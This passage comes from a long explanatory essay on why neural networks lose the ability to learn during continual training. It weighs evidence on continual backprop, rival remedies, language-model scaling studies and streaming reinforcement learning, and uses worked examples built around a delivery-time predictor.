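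*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) also attributes this loss to vanishing curvature. Its experiments include 2,000 ImageNet tasks without resets of the last layer's weights. Dohare and colleagues had reset those weights whenever the classes changed, which helped their network by in effect signaling that a new task had begun. An agent learning from the world would get no such signal.

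### Several causes, none of them always present

These changes happen alongside loss of plasticity, but it is hard to show which of them cause it. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*, tested the size of the weights, the number of inactive units and the rank of the features. For each measure, they built some learning problems in which networks with higher values learned better and others in which they learned worse. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made loss of plasticity worse even though the number of inactive units, the weight size and the effective rank stayed about the same.

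In a later paper, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues conclude that networks lose the ability to learn for several independent reasons. One is what they call zombie units, which are almost the reverse of dead units. A zombie unit's total is always positive, so the unit passes it on unchanged. It still learns, but it does nothing that a linear network couldn't do. If too many units become zombies, a deep network can represent little more than a shallow one.

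Another cause is the size of the numbers a network has to predict. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to predict random numbers from pictures of digits, after adding the same constant to every number. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later did at learning new numbers, even though the task had not changed during the original training. One very strong feature had come to represent the constant, and it drowned out the others. A network predicting delivery times could have a similar problem if every delivery took about 1,000 minutes and it had to learn from differences of two or three minutes.

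Treating one of these causes often did not stop another from reducing a network's plasticity. When Lyle and colleagues treated several together, their networks lost almost no plasticity on a range of artificial tasks.

Sutton's explanation therefore covers only part of the problem. Variety does decline, but the constant did harm in a different way, and a penalty on large weights kept the ImageNet network learning for at least 5,000 tasks without adding randomness.

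### Are the tests too artificial?

Engineers who train large models could object that these networks are tiny, that real tasks rarely change as suddenly as they do when pixels are scrambled, and that proper tuning would solve the problem.

Sutton and Javed are largely right about sudden changes. Lyle and colleagues had a network memorize random labels for photographs, then repeatedly changed some of the labels. When they changed 1% at a time, the network kept learning almost as well as before. Its ability to learn declined much faster when they changed 10% at a time, even though they changed the same number of labels overall.

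Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, did a similar experiment with handwritten digits. After 50 sudden changes of labels, an ordinary network's accuracy on its training images fell from perfect to chance level. When they blended each set of labels into the next in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed close to perfect. They found the same pattern when they trained a cut-down language model, T5 with only its first block of layers, on a series of simple ciphers.

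Liu and Mou also proved that a network can follow a moving solution if each move is small enough, but their proof assumes that each change only slightly stretches or turns the error surface, so that every old solution has a new one close by. Real changes may not meet that assumption. Their blended labels also pass through a midpoint at which every label is equally likely, so the network in effect unlearns the old labels before it learns the new ones. When customers gradually change their habits, the data doesn't pass through such a midpoint.

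The problem can also arise without sudden changes. The ant's performance collapsed on a floor that never changed, although the data it learned from changed with its own behaviour. Dohare and colleagues gave a network of five inner units a stream in which one input at a time changed occasionally. They tried six versions of the function that each unit applies to its total, and the errors fell at first and then rose with all six.

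Tuning matters too. Dohare and colleagues tried a wide range of step sizes, and their CIFAR-100 network already used the standard techniques for such networks. But the best tuning depends on the goal, as *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) shows. Weight decay, the gradual shrinking of weights that FADE also uses, is usually set to 0.1 for language models. Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different settings, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as mathematics and medical questions. Among models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, those with a setting of 1.0 learned these tasks best. At 140 tokens per weight, the best setting was 0.3. In some cases, the model that was worse at the end of pretraining was better after fine-tuning.

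A lab that chooses its settings by how well a model predicts text may therefore be reducing the model's plasticity without noticing. On this evidence, labs could avoid some of the loss of plasticity in large models without a new algorithm. But Han and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one task at a time, so their results don't show whether stronger weight decay would keep a model learning through hundreds of tasks.

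Larger networks keep their ability to learn for longer. With the scrambled digits, Dohare and colleagues compared networks of 100 to 10,000 units per layer over 150 tasks. The smallest networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some. None of these networks was a language model, and in 2024 the researchers thought a systematic study of large language models would be too expensive to carry out.

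### Eight languages in turn

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports such a study on eight small language models, all transformers, trained at the AI company Zyphra. Hernandez-Garcia also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. The models had between 5 million and 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Each model was trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, before returning to English with new text. The models went through this cycle up to 48 times.

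After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which is unrelated to the other eight languages. They measured its average error while it learned, then threw the copy away, so Vietnamese was new to the model every time.

At first, learning other languages helped the larger models with Vietnamese. Later, all eight models got worse at learning it. The researchers estimated when each model was at its best and fitted a formula to the results:

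tasks before the decline = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.827

| Number of weights | Tasks before the decline | Tokens read by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion |
| 1 billion (predicted) | 360 | 1.8 trillion |
| 7 billion (predicted) | about 1,800 | 9 trillion |

According to the formula, a model ten times as large can learn for only 6.7 times as long before it starts to decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that greater size delays loss of plasticity but can't prevent it. The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The exact rate is less certain, because it comes from only eight models, and the one with 53 million weights lasted as long as the one with 83 million. A standard regression on their figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the exponent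 of about 0.58 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value at which the delay would grow in proportion to the size of the model.

The researchers also trained their three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together. These models too eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, so sudden switches between languages don't fully explain the decline either. The decline came later for the 27-million-weight model, which fell below its first score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when it was trained on one language at a time.

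No single cause stood out. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the model with 12 million weights, which was among the worst affected, had no such increase in nearly inactive units after the fifth cycle. The model with 106 million weights kept getting worse while its weights shrank on average.

The decline was also small, and differences in how well each language prepared the models for Vietnamese often hid it. The researchers mainly compared each model with its own score after the first cycle. A model that has declined by this measure may still learn Vietnamese much faster than a fresh one. For example, the formula predicts that Meta's Llama 3 8B would start to decline after about 10 trillion tokens of training. It was trained on 15 trillion, and engineers have still fine-tuned it successfully for many purposes.

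### Harder to fine-tune, or quicker to forget?

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found a decline in OLMo-1B, an open, general-purpose model with a billion weights, built by others. Its developers had published versions from many points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the versions trained for longer did better on standard tests. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token version was no better than one trained on half as many tokens. A related model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

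Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that both results fit their formula, which predicts that the decline begins at 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 9 trillion for the larger. But Springer and colleagues found that much of the decline came from forgetting rather than loss of plasticity. They pretrained small models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The longer a model had trained, the more damage the noise did. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, so a model that has trained for longer loses more of what it knew. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, later versions learned the new task as well as earlier ones but lost more of their other abilities. Only the lower score on following instructions looks like loss of plasticity.

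Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, go further and describe such models as "shifted towards plasticity", meaning they learn new things and forget old ones more quickly. They trace this to the common practice of reducing the step size towards the end of pretraining. Smaller steps let the model settle into a narrower valley in the error landscape, where even a slight change to its weights sharply increases the error. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports this explanation, since models steered towards wider valleys in pretraining could learn more for the same amount of forgetting.

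So OLMo-1B is weaker evidence for Sutton's claim than it first appears. The Zyphra experiment is better evidence, because the researchers measured only how well the models learned something new and kept the step size constant after a short warm-up in each task. But its largest model was less than a third the size of OLMo-1B.

### Models that could still learn

Sequoia Capital titled the interview "Why AI Models Stop Learning". Released models stop because companies choose to freeze them, not because of loss of plasticity, and most could keep learning if their owners let them. Engineers routinely fine-tune finished models, and Cursor keeps updating Composer while people use it. The *Nature* paper predicts that loss of plasticity will matter little when a company trains a model once and then fine-tunes it on a few tasks.

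The experiments are about what might happen if a company unfroze a model and kept training it for years. At one update every five hours, Composer would go through about 1,750 updates a year, close to the number of tasks that ruined the ImageNet network's ability to learn. But programming changes much less from day to day than the ImageNet tasks did, where the network might go from telling cats from houses to telling stop signs from school buses, so Composer might keep learning far longer. Frequent replacement would also hide the problem, since a model restarted from fresh weights every few months might never train long enough to decline.

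### Testing a frontier model

An inexpensive first test could use open models whose developers have published versions saved throughout pretraining. Researchers would teach every version the same new material, such as a language absent from the training data, and find the best step size for each version. They would score new learning separately from the loss of old abilities, to avoid mistaking forgetting for loss of plasticity. A model with 7 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would be a good choice, because the Zyphra formula predicts that its ability to learn would start to decline at about 9 trillion.

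Only a large lab could find out whether the effect matters in frontier models. The lab would take a release-ready model and keep training it on several years of user sessions, news and new code. At regular intervals, it would also train a model of the same size from scratch on all the data so far, as Dohare and colleagues did with CIFAR-100. It would then teach copies of both models something neither had seen, such as a newly invented programming language. Both would need well-chosen weight decay, or the test might only show that the settings were poor.

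If the older model learned the new language as well as the fresh one, frontier models would not yet need Sutton's second remedy, new random units. If it did worse, the lab would have to weigh the gap against the cost of repeating all of the pretraining. A model 5% less accurate than a fresh one, as on CIFAR-100, could still be worth keeping.

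## Does adding new random units restore the ability to learn?

When a network has used up its variety, Sutton wants to keep supplying more. Backpropagation, which he told Huang and Lin is "a very slow process", changes a weight only in the direction that reduces the current error, and it can't strengthen a response to Sundays that no unit has. He wants a second process to propose new units before anyone knows whether they will help. Training them with backpropagation then shows whether they do, and the whole method is called generate and test. Dohare and colleagues trace the idea to Pandemonium, Oliver Selfridge's 1959 design. Sutton and Rupam Mahmood tried it in 2013 on networks with one inner layer, and continual backprop extends it to deep networks.

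### How continual backprop picks a unit to replace

Continual backprop is ordinary backpropagation plus a replacement step. For each unit, the program stores an age and a score. After every update it works out how much the unit is contributing to the next layer, ignoring minus signs, and mixes the result into the score:

contribution = size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

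score ← 0.99 × score + 0.01 × contribution

Suppose the delivery firm's network processes a rush-hour trip in July, and three of its units look like this:

| Unit | Output | Outgoing weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush hour | 2 | 0.5 and −0.3 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Trip length | 5 | 0.02 and −0.02 | 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 |
| Snow | 0 | 6 and 3 | 0 × 9 = 0 |

The trip-length unit is very active but has little effect on the next layer. The snow unit has large outgoing weights but currently outputs zero. One trip changes a unit's score only slightly, because each new contribution counts for 1%. If the snow unit had a score of 1.6 on the last snowy day and has output zero ever since, its score takes 207 updates to fall below 0.2.

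On every update, the program does the following in each layer:

1. Change the weights by backpropagation.
2. Add one to each unit's age and update its score.
3. Count the mature units, meaning those older than a set number of updates (the maturity threshold).
4. Multiply that count by the replacement rate and add the result to a running total.
5. When the total passes one, replace the mature unit with the lowest score and subtract one from the total.

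In a layer of 1,000 mature units with a replacement rate of 0.0001, the total grows by 0.1 per update, so the program replaces one unit about every ten updates. Dohare and colleagues mostly used slower rates. For the 512-unit last layer of their CIFAR-100 network, the rate was 0.00001, or about one unit every 200 updates. That still adds up to roughly 5,400 replacements over the whole experiment, about ten times the number of units in the layer.

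A replacement unit gets random incoming weights, drawn as they were at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero. The next layer multiplies the unit's output by those zeros, so the unit at first adds nothing to the prediction. Backpropagation can then change the outgoing weights. Suppose the unit feeds straight into the prediction, its output on the next trip is 2, and the prediction is 3 minutes too short. With a step size of 0.1, its outgoing weight rises from zero to 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. Its incoming weights can now learn too, because changing them had no effect on the error while the outgoing weight was zero. The maturity threshold gives the unit time for this. Without it, a new unit would start with the lowest score in the layer and be replaced next.

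Adding the new unit doesn't change the prediction, but removing the old one does, unless its contribution was zero. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a version that reduces this change by adding the old unit's average contribution to the next layer as a constant. This version also scores units by how much their output varies. A unit that outputs 5 for every trip would score well under the original formula, even though a constant could replace it.

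### Results on the *Nature* tasks

Dohare and colleagues tried continual backprop on the tasks where ordinary networks had lost the ability to learn. On the pairs of ImageNet classes, the network was still doing slightly better than a fresh one after 5,000 tasks. It reached its best accuracy on the 5,000th task in ten passes through the pictures, while a fresh network needed about 125. On CIFAR-100, it ended with 76.13% accuracy on all 100 classes, no worse than a network trained from scratch.

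The researchers compared adding new random units with several common techniques. L2 regularization penalizes large weights and works much like weight decay. Shrink and perturb combines L2 regularization with a little random noise in every weight.

| Method | ImageNet pairs | CIFAR-100 | Scrambled digits | Simulated ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | Fell to about 77% | – | Steady decline | – |
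| L2 regularization | Kept improving for 5,000 tasks | 5% behind a fresh network | Slower decline | Stable, but with a poor gait |
| Shrink and perturb | No decline | Less than 5% behind | Almost no decline | About the same as L2 |
| Dropout | – | – | Faster decline | – |
| Adam | – | – | Severe decline | Stopped walking |
| Continual backprop | No decline, highest accuracy | Level with a fresh network | No decline | Kept improving (with slight L2) |

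The ant is the most impressive case. The program with continual backprop was still improving after 50 million steps on the floor that never changed, where the standard program had collapsed. L2 regularization alone prevented the collapse only when it was so strong that the ant got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. With continual backprop, a tenth of that strength was enough.

According to the *Nature* paper's abstract, sustained deep learning "requires a random, non-gradient component". That is a stronger claim than this table supports. L2 regularization, which adds no randomness, also worked on the ImageNet pairs. The results show that adding new random units works better than the alternatives the researchers tried, but not that it is the only method that could work.

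### The difficulty of choosing the settings

Continual backprop takes little extra computation, because it needs only two extra numbers per unit and computes the scores from values the network already has. Choosing its settings is harder. A wide range of replacement rates worked for the scrambled digits, but the ant's performance depended heavily on the rate. Without some L2 regularization, performance was so sensitive to the settings that the researchers reported only the results of continual backprop combined with L2.

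Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, found the same weakness in several methods. For continual backprop and for shrink and perturb, making the main setting ten times stronger than its best value could lower average accuracy by 72 percentage points or more.

The choice of settings matters more for a continual learner than for an ordinary network. Dohare and colleagues chose the settings for ImageNet by running the sequence of 5,000 tasks many times and keeping the values with the highest average performance. An agent that learns over a single lifetime can't start over to try a different replacement rate.

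The score also needs to be adjusted for the type of unit. Some networks use tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. A unit stuck near either limit can hardly learn, but its output is large in magnitude, so the original formula would give it a good score. For robots with such networks, *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) changes the score to favour units further from the limits. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a rule of thumb and doesn't capture how a unit affects the network's output as a whole.

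### Better ways to choose what to reset

Farias and Jozefiak's own method, self-normalized resets, records how long each unit usually goes between non-zero outputs, and resets the unit when its current run of zeros is longer than nearly all the earlier ones. Suppose a unit is reset when its run of zeros would have less than a 1% chance of happening in a healthy unit. A unit that normally responds to half of trips would be reset after 7 trips without a response, and one that normally responds to 1 in 100 after about 460. A single limit for all units would reset the first too late or the second too soon.

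They compared methods on four series of tasks. In two, the network had to memorize labels that the researchers randomly reassigned for every task. The table gives average accuracy on the last tenth of the tasks, with plain updates.

| Method | Scrambled digits | Random labels, digits | Random labels, photographs | ImageNet pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 71% | 11% | 18% | 78% |
| Layer normalization | 69% | 14% | 96% | 82% |
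| L2 regularization | 82% | 80% | 95% | 83% |
| Pull towards starting weights | 83% | 91% | 97% | 83% |
| Shrink and perturb | 83% | 92% | 97% | 85% |
| Continual backprop | 84% | 95% | 96% | 84% |
| Self-normalized resets | 85% | 97% | 99% | 89% |

Continual backprop does well in these tests but never has the highest accuracy. When Adam replaced plain updates, its accuracy on the randomly labelled photographs dropped to 33%, while all three methods that pull on the weights scored 97% or 98%. Self-normalized resets had or tied for the highest accuracy in every column with either optimizer. In all but one of the tests, changing that method's only setting within a reasonable range lowered accuracy by at most two points.

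Sutton's own group has found a different problem, which appears in small networks. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, 2025) compared continual backprop, which replaces whole units, with resetting single weights. The second method estimates how much the error would change if a weight were zero, and gives the least important weights new random values. On scrambled digits, both methods worked in a network with 100 units per layer. With ten units per layer, where each replacement removes a tenth of the layer, continual backprop lost accuracy and resetting weights did not.

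Continual backprop also failed to preserve plasticity when the larger network used layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs for each example so that they average zero and have a standard spread. Nearly all language models use a form of normalization. The small-network result also matters for Sutton's philosophy. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that if the big world hypothesis is right, a learner is always small compared with what it has to learn, so a remedy shouldn't depend on having spare units.

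### Does the variety have to be new?

Several rival methods keep a network plastic without adding new random weights. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) introduced the simplest, L2 Init. It works like L2 regularization but pulls each weight towards its own starting value instead of zero. If training has moved a weight from 0.2 to 1.5, and the pull is 1% of the remaining distance per update, the weight returns to about 0.68 after 100 updates, unless current tasks still depend on it and backpropagation holds it in place. Weights that have fallen out of use therefore gradually return towards their random starting values, and the network can use that randomness again.

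Lyle and colleagues succeeded by combining layer normalization with weight decay, which also helped in Atari games. Layer normalization alone was much less reliable, as its results on the digits in Farias and Jozefiak's comparison show. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that layer normalization let agents keep learning their training tasks but didn't consistently help them in situations outside their training. Adding either L2 Init or a gentle form of shrink and perturb solved the problem both on the training tasks and outside them.

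Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) made the most recent head-to-head comparison, in *Load Balancing Neurons*. They measure the share of examples for which a unit's total is positive. This share is 0% for a dead unit and 100% for a zombie unit, which behaves like part of a linear network. Their program aims for 50%. After each batch, it adds 0.001 to a unit's total if the unit has been active too rarely and subtracts 0.001 if too often. This revives dying units before they need replacing, without erasing what they have learned.

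Their experiments reproduced the main *Nature* result on CIFAR-100, where continual backprop again kept performing about as well as networks trained from scratch. But L2 Init did better than continual backprop, and load balancing did better than training from scratch. On ImageNet pairs, layer normalization without its usual adjustable scale and shift, combined with L2 regularization, worked best. In six Atari games, load balancing beat continual backprop in five and tied in the other. That comparison may overstate load balancing's advantage, because both agents used layer normalization, and continual backprop had done badly with it in the Alberta group's experiments.

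The margins on ImageNet were small. Load balancing added about one percentage point to a network that already had L2 regularization and batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output across a batch. The researchers could detect a difference this small only because they ran every method on the same sequences of tasks. *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (Künzel, Jaziri and Ramesh, 2025) also matched or beat the leading methods on this benchmark, with less computation. Its method changes the function that units apply to their totals so that units don't go silent, and gradually reduces the updates to early layers.

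One theoretical argument for resets comes from Farias and Jozefiak, who studied a single unit learning a target that an opponent chooses after seeing the unit's starting weights. They proved that with plain updates, the unit's average error may never shrink to the best possible level, even with L2 regularization. If the program can recognize when the unit is stuck and give it new random weights, the excess error shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to ln T / T after T updates. The proof assumes perfect recognition and only one unit, but it shows why a dead unit may need changes that don't come from backpropagation. Load balancing also makes such changes, since its adjustments don't follow the gradient. So Sutton has a good case that some networks need more than gradients, but his case that they need new randomness is weaker.

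### Trials on transformers

Continual backprop has done much worse in transformers. Farias and Jozefiak trained a small transformer on 32,768 tokens of *The Tempest*, then repeatedly shuffled the vocabulary so that each word stood for a different one and trained it again, for 500 tasks in total. They also trained a vision transformer with 5.3 million weights on ImageNet pairs. The table shows how well the networks learned their training material in the last 50 tasks. For Shakespeare, it gives the typical probability the network assigned to the correct next token, converted from the average error.

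| Method | Shakespeare | ImageNet pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 5% | 64% |
| Continual backprop | 5% | 70% |
| Self-normalized resets | 5% | 66% |
| L2 regularization | 73% | 81% |
| Pull towards starting weights | 22% | 92% |
| Self-normalized resets, with L2 on attention weights | 91% | 93% |

Resets alone barely helped because they apply only to ordinary units, and much of the damage was in attention, which has no such units. The weights that produce queries and keys kept growing. If both sets of weights roughly triple, the match score between a query and a key becomes about ten times as large. Two earlier tokens with scores of 1 and 2 get 27% and 73% of the attention. With scores of 10 and 20, the second gets more than 99.99%, so the first has almost no influence.

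L2 regularization keeps those weights small but doesn't stop ordinary units from becoming inactive. When the researchers made the Shakespeare network 16 times as large and gave it more text, the share of inactive units under L2 regularization rose from 0.06% to 32.9%, and adding resets helped more than it had in the smaller network. Large language models might therefore need both L2 regularization and resets.

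Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 in stages. After training on all 100 classes, it was almost ten percentage points less accurate than one trained from scratch. More than half of this gap came from a fault in layer normalization, whose scaling weights had shrunk until little of the error signal could pass through. Correcting the normalization formula reduced the gap to four points. They then added continual backprop, but only between the ordinary layers, since nobody had worked out how to apply it to attention. It performed about as well as the other reset methods for 19 of the 20 stages and became unstable in the last. Resetting individual weights was stable and came closest to the accuracy of a network trained from scratch, but didn't match it.

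These are small networks, and the best combinations did preserve most of their plasticity. But when Javed says the new algorithms could "absolutely" work for language models, he can't mean continual backprop as published, because someone would first have to extend it to attention and make it work with layer normalization.

### Can replacing units cause forgetting?

In the interview, Sutton proposed separate step sizes to address forgetting and introduced new units for "sustained learning", which is a matter of plasticity. In its summary, Sequoia Capital instead credits the ideas behind continual backprop with curing forgetting.

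Sutton's *Nature* paper states that continual backprop in its current form "does not tackle the forgetting problem". His 2025 paper on resetting weights finds no evidence that such methods prevent forgetting and says they probably make it worse.

By July the snow unit's score is close to zero, because the score reflects only recent trips. Continual backprop therefore replaces the unit, and when snow falls in December the network has to learn about snow again. Ordinary backpropagation would have left the unit's weights alone all summer, since a unit that outputs zero gets no updates. Self-normalized resets would probably reset it too. They allow more time for a unit that is consistently rarely active, but the snow unit was often active for weeks and then inactive for months, so the usual gaps between its activations are short.

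Continual backprop can still help a network keep a skill it uses all the time. The ant on the unchanging floor had to walk in every attempt, so the units it needed kept high scores. This may be why, unlike the standard program, it did not forget how to walk.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) also provide some indirect evidence in *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning*. They measured whether a network's internal features for each class still lined up with the output weights meant to recognize it. Over up to 30 tasks, the two drifted steadily apart under ordinary backpropagation, but with continual backprop the drift soon levelled off. However, L2 regularization had the same effect, and good alignment doesn't guarantee that the network still gives the right answers.

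Loss of plasticity isn't the main problem in every task. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backprop generally failed to improve on a standard program in simulated robot tasks, and concludes that the agents' main difficulty was retaining what they had learned. Elastic weight consolidation had the opposite problem in the experiments of *NeuMoSync* (2026). It protects old knowledge by holding important weights in place, but it lost significant plasticity.

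One method tries to solve both problems with a single rule. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, give every weight a usefulness between 0 and 1, based on how much the error would rise without it. Their algorithm, UPGD, then changes each weight by

step size × (usual update direction + random noise) × (1 − usefulness).

Ignoring the noise, with a step size of 0.1 and an update direction of 3, a useless weight moves by 0.3 and one with a usefulness of 0.95 moves by only 0.015. Useful weights are nearly frozen, while useless ones keep moving and get most of the noise. This resembles Sutton's two remedies combined, although the program calculates the protection from a formula instead of learning it. But it also estimates usefulness from recent data, so in July it would leave the snow unit's weights unprotected.

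Sutton hopes to combine step sizes and new units "really well". In principle, new units could take on new knowledge while small step sizes protect the old. But as published, the two methods could also conflict. Even if the snow unit's weights had tiny step sizes, continual backprop would still replace the unit, because its score doesn't take step sizes into account. In July, the snow unit and a dead unit both output zero on every trip, so a program could tell them apart only with a record going back to February.

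## Can a network learn from a single stream without stored data?

Oak Lab wants to avoid storing past data, such as a record of last February's trips. A streaming learner updates its weights once on each moment's data, then discards it. It may keep running totals, such as a score for each unit or a step size for each weight, as long as the storage they need doesn't grow with its experience. But it can't revisit old data, so if it learned too little from a snowy trip, it has to wait until it snows again to learn more.

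The original reinforcement learning algorithms learned from a single stream without stored data, mostly using small tables or linear networks. That changed with deep networks, for reasons that Oak Lab still has to overcome.

### Why deep reinforcement learning stores its experience

In 2015 DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen, using a deep network and a replay buffer of the last million moments of play. For each update, it trained on a random batch from the buffer.

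Random batches help partly because they are more varied than a run of neighbouring moments, which are very alike. A random sample from months of trips mixes wet and dry weather. Averaging also helps, because any one moment is a poor guide to how the weights should change, and the average of 32 independent moments is almost six times less noisy than a single one.

Batches also make it easier to choose a step size. In the first delivery example, a step size of 0.1 exactly corrected the prediction for a wet 3 km trip. Suppose the next trip is 10 km, also in the wet. With the original weights of 4 and 5, the network predicts 45 minutes, and the trip takes 48. The same step size changes the prediction by 0.1 × 3 × (10 × 10 + 1 × 1) = 30.3 minutes, so the network now predicts 75.3. In a large batch, this trip would have changed the weights less because its update would have been averaged with those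 from other trips.

Storing and replaying data takes a lot of memory and computation, though. A million Atari frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels at one byte per pixel, take up about 7 gigabytes. SAC, a popular algorithm for controlling robots, typically trains on 256 stored moments for every new one. A data centre can handle that, but a small robot may not have enough memory or time.

In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) coined the term "stream barrier" for what happens when engineers remove the stored data. In a September 2026 revision of the paper, they cut the buffers and batches of standard algorithms to a single moment and tried 30 settings on every task. They scored each method from 0, for acting at random, to 1, for any method's best result on that task. The standard algorithms learned almost nothing. DQN's median score on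 58 Atari games was below 0.001. On 50 simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk, SAC scored 0.044 and PPO scored 0.072.

### Learning before the outcome is known

A streaming learner also has to learn before it knows the final outcome. If a courier sets off at noon and arrives at 12:26, the true travel time isn't known until then, when the learner should already have discarded the data from noon. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts Monte Carlo methods, which wait for the whole episode to finish, with temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988. TD learning uses the learner's own next prediction in place of the missing outcome, so it can update at every step.

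Suppose the network predicts how many minutes remain at three points on a route: 20 at the depot, 12 at the bridge and 5 at the market. At each point, the program computes

TD error = minutes since the last point + prediction here − prediction at the last point.

If the courier takes 10 minutes to reach the bridge, the error is 10 + 12 − 20 = 2. The trip already looks 2 minutes longer than expected, so the program can correct the prediction it made at the depot without knowing when the courier will arrive.

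On its own, this rule passes news back slowly. If there is a delay after the market, only the market's prediction changes on that trip. The bridge's prediction changes on the next trip, and the depot's on the one after that. Eligibility traces speed this up. A trace is a number that records how recently the learner used a prediction, and it fades by a factor λ at each step. Every update then changes all recent predictions in proportion to their traces:

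1. Multiply every trace by λ.
2. Add 1 to the trace of the point the courier has just left.
3. Change each prediction by step size × TD error × its trace.

With λ and the step size both at 0.5, a 26-minute trip goes like this:

| Leg | Minutes | TD error | Traces (depot, bridge, market) | Predictions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | 10 | 10 + 12 − 20 = 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (21, 12, 5) |
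| Bridge to market | 7 | 7 + 5 − 12 = 0 | (0.5, 1, 0) | (21, 12, 5) |
| Market to customer | 9 | 9 + 0 − 5 = 4 | (0.25, 0.5, 1) | (21.5, 13, 7) |

The delay on the last leg changed all three predictions at once. Without traces, they would have ended at (21, 12, 7).

In a neural network, each weight has its own trace z. Instead of adding 1, the program adds the gradient, which is how much the prediction would change if that weight changed slightly. It usually also applies a discount γ, often 0.99, which makes distant rewards count for less. The rule becomes

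z ← γ × λ × z + gradient

w ← w + step size × TD error × z.

The learner carries a summary of its recent past, with one number per weight, however long that past is. It uses the summary to work out which weights deserve credit for what just happened. The summary doesn't provide the varied data of a replay buffer, so a week of rain can still ruin the dry-weather prediction.

Traces can also make learning less stable. They add up when successive gradients point the same way, and a single surprising moment then changes many weights by a large amount. For years, researchers rarely got traces to work in deep networks.

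### A limit on how far one update can go

In 2024, Elsayed and his co-authors at the University of Alberta got networks to learn this way by combining mostly known techniques. They rescaled the inputs and rewards as they arrived, used layer normalization, and started with about 90% of the weights at zero so that an update for one situation would interfere less with others. The main new technique was a limit on how far an update could overshoot its target.

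An update overshoots if it changes the sign of the error. The 10 km trip was 3 minutes longer than the network predicted, and after the update the prediction was 27.3 minutes too long. The safest remedy is to try an update, check whether it went too far, and shrink it until it doesn't. But each check means running the network again. Elsayed and colleagues replaced the check with a formula that sets the largest allowed step size:

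largest step size = 1 / (κ × size of error × sum of the traces' sizes),

where κ is a safety factor of 2 or 3 and the program treats errors smaller than 1 as 1.

For the 10 km trip, the gradients are the inputs, 10 and 1. With κ at 2, the limit is 1 / (2 × 3 × 11), or about 0.015. That changes the prediction by 4.6 minutes instead of 30.3, which still overshoots, but by much less. The formula assumes that gradients don't vary by more than about 1 between moments, so the other techniques have to keep the numbers small. If the network measured distance in units of 10 km, both inputs would be 1, the limit would be 0.083, and the prediction would rise by half a minute without overshooting.

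The researchers removed one technique at a time to find out which mattered. The agent stopped improving when they removed either the limit on overshooting or the rescaling of inputs and rewards. Removing layer normalization badly hurt its performance in every task, while starting with ordinary dense weights only slowed its learning.

The new algorithms used the same settings for every task and did well on several simulated bodies. They needed fewer steps than PPO to learn two humanoid tasks and the ant task. Over 20 million steps, PPO's performance deteriorated in all the tasks shown, while the streaming agent kept improving. In tasks where a simulated dog had to stand or walk, SAC broke down before the end, and the streaming agent beat both SAC and PPO. It also did better than DQN in nine of 15 Atari games and worse in the other six.

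However, the formula adds up the traces of the whole network, so the more weights there are, the less each can move, which is a problem for Oak Lab's ambitions. With ten times as many weights and traces of the same size, each weight would move a tenth as far. In their revision, Elsayed and colleagues therefore gave each weight its own limit. The program stores the largest recent update computed for that weight, reduces the stored value by half over about 14,000 steps, and divides each new update by it. This prevents any weight from moving further than the step size.

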